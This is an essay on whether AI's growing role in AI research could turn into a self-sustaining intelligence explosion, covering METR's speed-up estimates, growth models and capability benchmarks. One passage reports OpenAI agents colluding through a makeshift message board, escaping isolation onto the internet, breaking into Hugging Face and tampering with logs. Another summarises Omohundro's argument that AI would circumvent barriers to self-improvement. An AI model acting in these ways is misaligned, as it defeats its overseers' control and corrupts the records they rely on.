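At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one. The lowest figure, 1.1, would mean the pace had barely changed. METR offers two explanations for why the speed-up was smaller among all developers than at Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

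METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Kwa's calculation, which used lines of code and no benchmark scores, gave about 1.8. This rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are uncertain enough for it to be a coincidence.

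Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

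The public evidence is also mostly benchmark results, which are a weak guide to skills that are hard to score, such as choosing research directions. Most, but not all, of the METR staff involved agreed on the conclusion.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

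In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might still be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

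In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, replied on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed it already. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

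Anthropic's announcement is therefore a forecast, and it adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that progress has already doubled. The threshold is also hard to apply because the result depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff were already producing 2.5 times as much code per person as before by the last quarter of 2025. METR's earlier period, which ended that October, may therefore include some help from AI. If so, progress has sped up by more than METR's factor of 1.9 since before AI helped at all.

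### A jump, a faster pace or a runaway?

The same speed-up could be a one-off jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. It could also be a lasting shift to a faster, steady pace, or the start of an acceleration that sustains itself without more people or chips.

The idea of a jump comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Before METR's study, Todd (2026) considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether the result was a fluke, the effect of a single large increase in compute, or the start of faster growth. Mowshowitz says the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. METR's data on unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because those models kept improving faster than the old trend.

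Some of METR's 1.9 could still come from a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. This analysis is informal and uses only a few data points.

A new way of training models apparently raised the pace of AI progress once, and the pace then held steady. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change was about as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic, and it happened when AI could do very little research. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without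 reasoning. AI research assistants could also raise the pace to a new steady level if each new generation helps only slightly more than the last.

Even that earlier change was hard to measure precisely. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. A sudden jump followed by a steeper straight line fitted the data best, but other curves also fitted, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate.

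METR has only about a year of data since the latest change, which is too little to distinguish a steady faster pace from one that is still rising. Suppose Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year, then rose by 29 the next year. At a steady pace, it would have gained 14.5 points six months into that year. If the pace had climbed evenly from 20 to 38 points a year, it would have gained about 12. The two paths are never much more than 2 points apart, and the uncertainty about a single model can be larger than that. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro is almost 7 points wide.

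After a second year the difference would be obvious, with the steady path up 58 points in total and the rising path up 76. Until then, the shape of the curve can't confirm or rule out an explosion, a limit Ord warned applies to all short records.

Even a clearly rising pace wouldn't prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because companies keep adding chips. METR doesn't think that faster growth in training compute explains the speed-up, but even steady growth in compute adds to progress. Kwa puts that growth at threefold a year, which in Greenblatt's formula is enough to raise the total input to research by about 60% a year. METR's figures also don't measure how much each new model adds to research effort, so they can't replace the rough estimate of 9% per index point, which is below the roughly 15% that the loop would need to sustain itself. A company could therefore get faster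 every year even if its loop were too weak to sustain itself, and stop accelerating when it could no longer add chips so quickly.

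## Would the process drive itself, or be pulled along by outside forces?

Outside forces have driven AI progress so far, though AI systems have done a growing share of the work. Companies keep adding chips, staff and money, and the best available estimate is that progress would slow if they stopped adding more. This could change if AI becomes much more useful to researchers or earns enough to pay for its own chips. Even then, the process would depend on people who could cut off the chips, electricity or money.

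### What "self-driven" can mean

People who call AI progress self-driven may mean that AI does the research, that progress would keep accelerating without more outside help, or that AI systems themselves choose to improve. Any of these can be true without the others.

AI already does a good deal of the research. Chan and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its AI workforce.

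Self-sustaining acceleration matters more for an intelligence explosion. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would still speed up with outside inputs such as staff, money and chips held constant.

The idea that AI systems would choose to improve themselves comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set it out in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). If a robot whose only goal is to win at chess makes its learning algorithm more efficient, it will play better in every later game, so improving itself serves the goal. The same holds for almost any other goal. If designers block access to the robot's code, a capable enough robot will try to get around the barrier, perhaps by building a second program to do what it can't do itself. Omohundro called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves. The underlying paper,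 *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), is more cautious and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The argument applies to systems that pursue a stable goal and plan far ahead. Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything, because a change that subtly altered their goal would be a disaster by their current standards.

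That hesitation could be stronger when the successor is a different system from the AI that helps build it. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, an online post, distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers develop other, better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI redesigns itself but keeps its memories and goals. Companies now aim at the easy kind, and an AI with goals of its own might refuse to help build a successor that may want different things. Chalmers thought this was one of the motives that could prevent an explosion.

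For now, companies decide when to build the next model and assign the work to AI agents. AI systems that only follow instructions could still sustain an acceleration if the feedback loop were strong enough. With a weak loop, progress would be slow even if an AI made improving itself its main goal.

### What has pulled progress so far

The outside inputs have grown extremely fast. Cunningham and colleagues collected these estimates:

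| What grew | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total stock of AI chips | 3.3× |
| Compute used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4× to 5× |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023 to 2025 | 2× to 3× |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3×, with Anthropic well above that |
| Efficiency of pretraining algorithms | 3× |

They found no public record of how research spending has changed over time. But Chan and colleagues note that the leading companies are investing more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

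Nobody has measured precisely how much past progress came from compute and how much from ideas. A rough split is possible if doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it doubles about 2.2 times, and if efficiency grows threefold, it doubles about 1.6 times, so compute accounts for 58% of the progress and ideas for 42%. This is close to Tadepalli's estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, ideas' share rises to about 60%.

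Even the share of progress attributed to ideas depended heavily on outside inputs. Researchers found many of those ideas with a growing budget for experiments, and some of the best, such as the transformer, save more computation as training runs get larger.

If companies stopped adding chips and staff tomorrow, progress would immediately lose the contribution from growing compute. AI would also have to make up for the missing growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it has so far been too weak to do so, at 9% per index point when 15% is needed. Progress to date therefore doesn't meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but the shortfall is small enough that better data could reverse that result.

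METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with this. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and help from AI raises that to 29, AI accounts for the whole speed-up but slightly less than half of the progress, with the rest still coming from people and chips.

### Does technology accelerate of its own accord?

Kurzweil believes that acceleration is built into technology, so no particular company or investor matters much. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces more capable methods, which then produce the next stage. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself increases. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it.

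Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits sustained this growth in turn. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend. He concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

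The graph is good evidence that progress in computing can outlast any single technology, but much weaker evidence for a law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, points out that he takes an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. But the trend can't show what caused it. Kurzweil quotes a rival explanation from Randy Isaac of IBM, who suggested that the steady improvement of chips was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". If every chipmaker expects its competitors to double performance in two years, each will spend whatever it takes to keep up, and the graph will look the same. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind chips between 1971 and 2014 fits that explanation well.

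Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also depends partly on outside inputs. He argues that the growth rate rises because people move resources towards whatever is working. If they stopped, that part of the acceleration would stop too.

His second line of evidence is that the gaps between great innovations have been shrinking since the first cells. That depends on which innovations you count. People remember recent innovations better and include smaller ones from recent times, so almost any list compiled today will seem to speed up towards the present.

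### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in 2008, and again in person in 2011, about whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the scenario as a small team with very little compute building a system that improves itself from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Hanson expected growth to depend on contributions from the whole economy, and titled one of his posts "Shared AI Wins". In *New report*, the 2013 announcement of his paper on the returns to intelligence, Yudkowsky still listed as an open question whether to expect a "local" explosion in one project or a "global" one across the economy.

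Much of this dispute depends on what share of the improvements a project uses are its own. Suppose a company makes 5% of them and gets the other 95% from elsewhere, through published research, better chips and new tools. If AI speeds up the company's own research tenfold, its overall rate of improvement rises by only 45%. If the company makes 80% of the improvements itself, the same speedup makes the overall rate more than eight times as fast.

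Hanson has been closer to the truth so far. The leading models need enormous amounts of compute, and no company makes everything it depends on. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which researchers at Google developed, and trained them on text written by millions of people.

Full automation could change that. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such a company employs today. The developer might then make most of its own improvements and keep them secret, much as Anthropic removed evidence that could have helped competitors from METR's assessment. It would still have to buy chips made in other companies' factories, but this would matter less if the explosion came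 from software alone.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of living and working together. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

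They also have experimental evidence. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 seem to solve hard problems partly by simulating a debate in which participants with different views question and correct each other. The researchers deliberately strengthened this behavior and found that it helped. It had appeared without anyone training the models to debate, when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

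This is evidence that good reasoning is social, but it doesn't show that AI will go on needing human society. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the system, but the debates inside DeepSeek-R1 involve no people. If one model can stage a useful debate by itself, a company with a million copies could run the whole "city" on its own chips. The findings fit a single runaway project about as well as they fit Hanson's economy.

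Salvaggio doubts that a closed society of agents would keep improving. He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. The agents are usually copies with the same training, so their ideas converge, but a useful feedback loop needs variety. It also needs a signal of which changes are better and a way to revise that signal when it is misleading. People still provide much of both. On this view, self-improvement includes people judging the results, and their judgement is as much an outside input as electricity.

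The rejected papers from the shadow evaluations, which Salvaggio cites, support his description of current systems. But a laboratory full of agents isn't as closed as a microphone and a loudspeaker, because experiments bring in new information. If an agent predicts that a change will speed up training and training slows down instead, the result is information that none of the copies had. Experiments provide answers only to questions that someone thought to ask, though, and agents are still bad at choosing questions.

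### When better AI pays for more chips

Chips are part of the self-improvement loop if a company buys them with revenue from its last model. Better AI then brings in money, the money buys chips, and the chips help produce better AI. But if investors fund a data centre because they hope AI will make money one day, its chips are an outside input.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how this could work across a whole economy. Normally, reinvesting output in more machines brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many workers to use them. If AI can do some of the workers' tasks, investment adds labour as well. Growth becomes explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI ends up returning more than a dollar of output. "Explosive" here means that growth would reach infinity if the equations held for long enough.

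In their model, this happens once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. At 8%, steady growth is already twice as fast. Automating a research task in computer hardware contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors.

The 13% threshold is so low partly because the model leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important, and show that explosive growth is still possible with them if AI learns new tasks fast enough. Near the threshold, though, growth could take many decades to become dramatic. They also leave bottlenecks out of their most striking result, in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within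 six years.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for AI progress that can apply either to the whole economy or to one company:

$$\text{core loop} + \text{money for training} + \text{money for research} > 1$$

The first term is the core loop, in which better AI helps find better algorithms. The second covers revenue that pays for more training compute and data, and the third covers revenue that pays for more experiments and AI researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if the three terms add up to more than 1, even if none exceeds 1 alone.

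Suppose, as a rough example, that a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency and its next model scores 4.5 points higher. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the better model helps researchers enough to produce about 0.58 of another doubling. Suppose it also raises the company's budget by 23%, and the company expands its compute by the same proportion. Training compute then grows by 0.3 of a doubling. If compute makes up two thirds of the research budget, research effort grows by 0.2 of a doubling, and with an *r* of 1, efficiency grows by the same amount. The total is 1.08 doublings, more than the original one, so progress accelerates. If the better model had raised the budget by only 7%, the total would have been 0.75, and progress would have faded.

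With these numbers, the break-even point is a budget increase of about 19% for every 4.5 points, or about 52% if AI gave researchers no help. Revenue tripling each year while the best score rises by 14 points is growth of about 42% for every 4.5 points. But better models don't explain all of that growth, since some of it must come from customers who were slow to adopt the older ones. The wider loop could therefore be on either side of the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues leave a proper estimate to future work.

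The condition also doesn't account for how long each step takes, and turning revenue into new chips takes much longer than turning ideas into better software. Chips may also become more expensive if every AI company tries to buy more at once.

Most of the money currently comes from investors, not customers. Investors are also partly inside the loop, because an impressive new model makes them more willing to pay for the next one. But their funding depends on what they expect AI to earn, and those expectations can collapse much faster than sales.

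### Who is pushing, and who could stop it?

Competition gives companies a strong reason to start the loop. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research early, partly because doing so would give them a major advantage over their rivals. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing that advantage, so all of them might continue even if each would prefer that everyone move more slowly.

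Investors have made the race possible. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to Salvaggio. But this outside funding can't keep growing for long. An expense that made up 1% of the economy and tripled every year would exceed the whole economy in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues mention the worry that AI companies will "run out of GDP". Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, outside funding has to level off, and progress will then depend far more on the strength of the self-improvement loop.

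Rivalry between states could speed up AI development or end it abruptly. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. That gives a government a reason to hurry, as the cadets at West Point told Chalmers, but it also gives rivals a reason to threaten or attack the leader before the lead becomes decisive.

Local opposition is already slowing the construction of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) quotes Senator Roger Marshall as saying that "several dozen counties" in Kansas had imposed moratoriums by July. Marshall supported the counties, citing the centres' demand for electricity and water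 and the small number of permanent jobs. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* on 14 July that the push for a data-centre moratorium was also "going mainstream" among House Democrats.

How much outside forces matter depends on which feedback loop drives the process. A ban on new data centres would weaken a loop that relies on buying ever more chips, but it would do little to stop a software-driven intelligence explosion on the chips that companies already have.

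Regulators could act on the software loop directly, but they may not see it. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies have to report. They want governments to collect this information now and prepare ways to constrain an explosion, because one could move faster than lawmakers. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview suggests that even a hands-off government can change its mind quickly.

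The companies can also stop on their own initiative. When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in autumn 2026, people decided when to stop and when to start again. That kind of control requires AI systems to stay within the limits their developers set, and they don't always do so. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Their assignment had nothing to do with improving themselves, but they got around barriers much as Omohundro had predicted.

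## Is a runaway loop enough, or even needed, for machines to exceed human abilities?

A runaway loop might not be enough for machines to exceed people at everything, because AI research uses only some of the abilities people have. Machines don't need a runaway loop to exceed people at particular tasks. They have already solved mathematical problems that the leading experts couldn't solve, even though the best estimate is that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

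### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which matters in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds directly into AI research. A model could become superb at finding training methods without learning to negotiate contracts.

Better algorithms usually improve both narrow and broad capability, but they may not keep improving both equally. In the earlier accelerating example, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Suppose every doubling adds 4.5 points to narrow capability on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 4.5 points to broad capability, but each later one adds half as much as the one before, perhaps because the necessary data are running out.

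| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes | Narrow capability: points per month | Broad capability: points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.19 |

Narrow capability improves three times as fast by the end, while broad capability has almost stopped improving. Broad capability never gains more than 9 points in total, however long the loop runs.

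Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so broad capability would also accelerate only if each doubling added more than 76% as much as the last. Acceleration wouldn't guarantee large gains. If each doubling added 80% as much as the last, broad capability would keep speeding up, but its total gain would stay below 22.5 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling might let AI overtake people at improving algorithms but not at other practical work. They admit that this division is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also include much of mathematics and programming, and could produce new materials through computational chemistry. Progress in messier fields might remain slow.

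### When AI speeds up only one part

The loop could also stall within AI research, making an acceleration only a "growth spurt". In the earlier example, AI could improve only one of two processes that each used 50 units of compute. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double.

Each improvement starts to matter less long before that point. At first, making the process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After a tenfold improvement, the process accounts for only 5 of the remaining 55 units, so another 1% raises overall efficiency by about 0.09%. Progress stalls later if AI can improve more of the work. With 90 of the original 100 units open to improvement, overall efficiency could rise up to tenfold, and with 99, up to a hundredfold.

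Growth can pick up again after a spurt if AI learns to improve the other process, or if people improve it. While a spurt lasts, it could look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

The two problems could occur together. AI agents might make steady progress on research benchmarks but miss the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings or develop what Cunningham and colleagues call "vision" or "taste". The loop would then produce cheaper and faster machines with the same weaknesses.

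### Would skill at checkable tasks spread?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks depends on quick, clear results, which judgement calls rarely provide. A manager who hires the wrong person may not know for a year, and may never know how the other candidates would have done.

Physical work has clearer results, but each attempt is slow. If a program takes one second to test, one computer can test 86,400 versions in a day. A robot that takes ten minutes to make coffee can make at most 144 cups a day, and each cup uses up beans. Simulated kitchens would help, but only as far as they behave like real ones.

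Success in one checkable field doesn't guarantee the same success in another. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, gives Astra an index score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These gaps are small and can be smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so they are only weak evidence of uneven progress.

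The best argument that narrow progress will spread is that AI might discover better ways to learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying to raise its benchmark scores could invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. A model with such an algorithm could learn a job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does, rather than from millions of graded attempts. Researchers could also test for this ability automatically by giving models unfamiliar tasks and measuring how quickly they improve. A narrow loop may therefore be able to find the discovery that would make AI broadly capable.

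There is also some evidence that useful habits emerge from narrow training. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning began to include arguments against its own conclusions when its developers rewarded only correct answers, and this habit could help with problems whose answers nobody can grade.

AI has also improved at using ordinary computer programs, where a model has to understand what is on the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI may have trained Astra more on computer use, so the improvement doesn't show that skill spread from mathematics or coding.

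Chan and colleagues say the key question about data is how far this kind of training extends. If the loop produces a much better learning algorithm, an explosion in narrow capabilities could soon extend to broad ones. Otherwise, progress in each field may have to wait for data and experiments specific to that field.

### Counting coffee mugs

Models that solve research problems in mathematics still make mistakes that most people would notice at once. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected such mistakes from social media, sorted them by basic skill and wrote new test questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to fail. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have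 no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variations, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Some smaller models did far worse, and one scored only 18.6%.

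Part of this drop occurs because errors compound. If a model makes random errors 3% of the time, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. An agent with the same error rate at each step would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its errors. A machine whose best work exceeds people's can therefore still be hard to trust with a long, routine job.

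Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This suggests that better reasoning in words doesn't automatically improve a model's visual perception. The questions have exact answers, so a shortage of checkable tasks doesn't explain the failures, and developers can train models on such questions directly. This weakness may therefore not last.

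The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test, also filters its questions to keep them hard for models, and its designers warn that this filtering doesn't define human-level performance. People make careless mistakes too. The results are good evidence that AI ability is uneven, but not that the best models see worse than the average person in everyday use.

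### Where machines are already ahead

The clearest examples of machines overtaking experts come from mathematics. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth tier to FrontierMath, its collection of unpublished problems. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the new problems, spending weeks on research and then turning the result into a question that a program could grade. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

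The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems lasted 14 months before an AI solved nearly all of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, but this hardly affects the size of the increase.

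People already knew the answers to those problems, but in October OpenAI released papers on 372 open ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 234, or roughly 6%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Because these were major open problems from most areas of mathematics, a 6% success rate is not poor, as it would be on an examination.

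Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the proof on 20 November (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, describes how the prime numbers are spread out, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. OpenAI had already solved another Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September.

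AI's lead is uneven even within mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none. No person had solved any of these problems, so the result shows how far AI still has to go but doesn't show that people are ahead.

These results also illustrate narrow capability growing without an immediate effect elsewhere. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. Aaronson expected some uses to emerge once mathematicians understood the new ideas, but that understanding takes time.

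### How much of this needed the loop?

Most of the rise on FrontierMath happened while the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9% per index point for the period from February 2025 to mid-2026, below the threshold of about 15% for a self-sustaining loop. By summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2% on the revised fourth tier. Nobody has published a similar estimate covering the autumn results, but the earlier scores show that AI can reach expert level in a difficult field without a runaway loop.

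AI already helps to build AI, so these models aren't examples of progress without the loop. But a loop can contribute to progress without running away.

If, as METR roughly estimated, Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would have moved at about 1.18 times the old pace without AI's help. A year of progress at the faster pace would then have taken about 19 months. The true delay was probably shorter, because METR thought AI played a smaller part in late 2025. On these figures, the results would still have come without AI's help, but months later.

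Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero are clearer cases, because people designed both programs. AlphaGo Zero's practice against itself was a kind of feedback loop, but its learning algorithm stayed the same. However, each program exceeded people at only one game. No machine yet exceeds people at everything, so these cases can't show whether AI could do so without a stronger loop.

### Other routes past people

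The most obvious alternative to a runaway loop is steady progress led by people, with larger training runs and better ideas. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Ten more years at that pace would add 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Paying for this would be difficult, because if companies tripled their compute every year, they would need 59,000 times as much after ten years.

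Better hardware would help with this and would also let a company use more computation on each problem without changing the model. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human input. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. If computation became 50 times cheaper, ProofCouncil's result would cost about as much as Astra's does now. But spending about 50 times as much solved only two more problems, so hardware may be an expensive way to make up for a model's weaknesses.

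Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses several routes that don't start with today's kind of AI. One is whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. This wouldn't require a theory of intelligence, and an emulation could outpace people by running faster. However, nobody can yet scan or simulate a human brain in enough detail.

Biological enhancement would make people more intelligent. Bostrom estimates that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could add up to about 11.5 IQ points. The children would need two decades to grow up and would raise the level that machines had to exceed. They would contribute to this route mainly by designing better machines.

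Networks of people and machines might also exceed human abilities, as the Riemann proof illustrates. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of work guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. An expert and a model together proved the hypothesis, which neither mathematicians alone nor a model working from one prompt had done. This route relies on people, so it doesn't by itself produce machines that exceed human abilities unaided.

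Scaling and better hardware are the serious alternatives to a runaway loop for the next few years, because companies are already pursuing both and getting results. Brain emulation and biological enhancement look much slower. None of these routes excludes the others, and any of them could eventually strengthen the loop.

### What a runaway loop would add

A self-sustaining loop would mainly add speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could compress generations of progress into a short period, leaving workers and institutions less time to adapt. Even without a runaway loop, a tenfold speed-up of the kind Ord describes would have many of the same effects.

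A runaway could also matter if the other routes ran out of money or chips. Suppose steady scaling stalled while AI was still worse than people at half of all jobs. Human researchers could continue on the hardware they had, but they might need decades to close the gap. A software-driven runaway could close it much sooner, provided that it improved the abilities AI still lacked.

The loop would also change the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose a robot's skills depend on data that take two years to collect, however clever the AI is. If the AI's mathematical ability rises by 14 points a year, it will rise by 28 points while the data are collected. At ten times that pace, it will rise by 280. A runaway could therefore produce machines that are vastly better than people at mathematics and AI research but still clumsy at kitchen work.

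Chan and colleagues think such a gap could give society more time to respond before machines surpass people in general. But they warn that dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people still have to make and deliver each dose of vaccine.

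## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

Few researchers who have thought hard about an intelligence explosion rule it out, but opinions differ widely on how likely it is and how soon it could come. Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will be able to replace researchers or office workers range from 2027 to mid-century. These opinions are weaker evidence than measurements, though some of the people behind them have seen data that outsiders haven't.

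### Company researchers and academics

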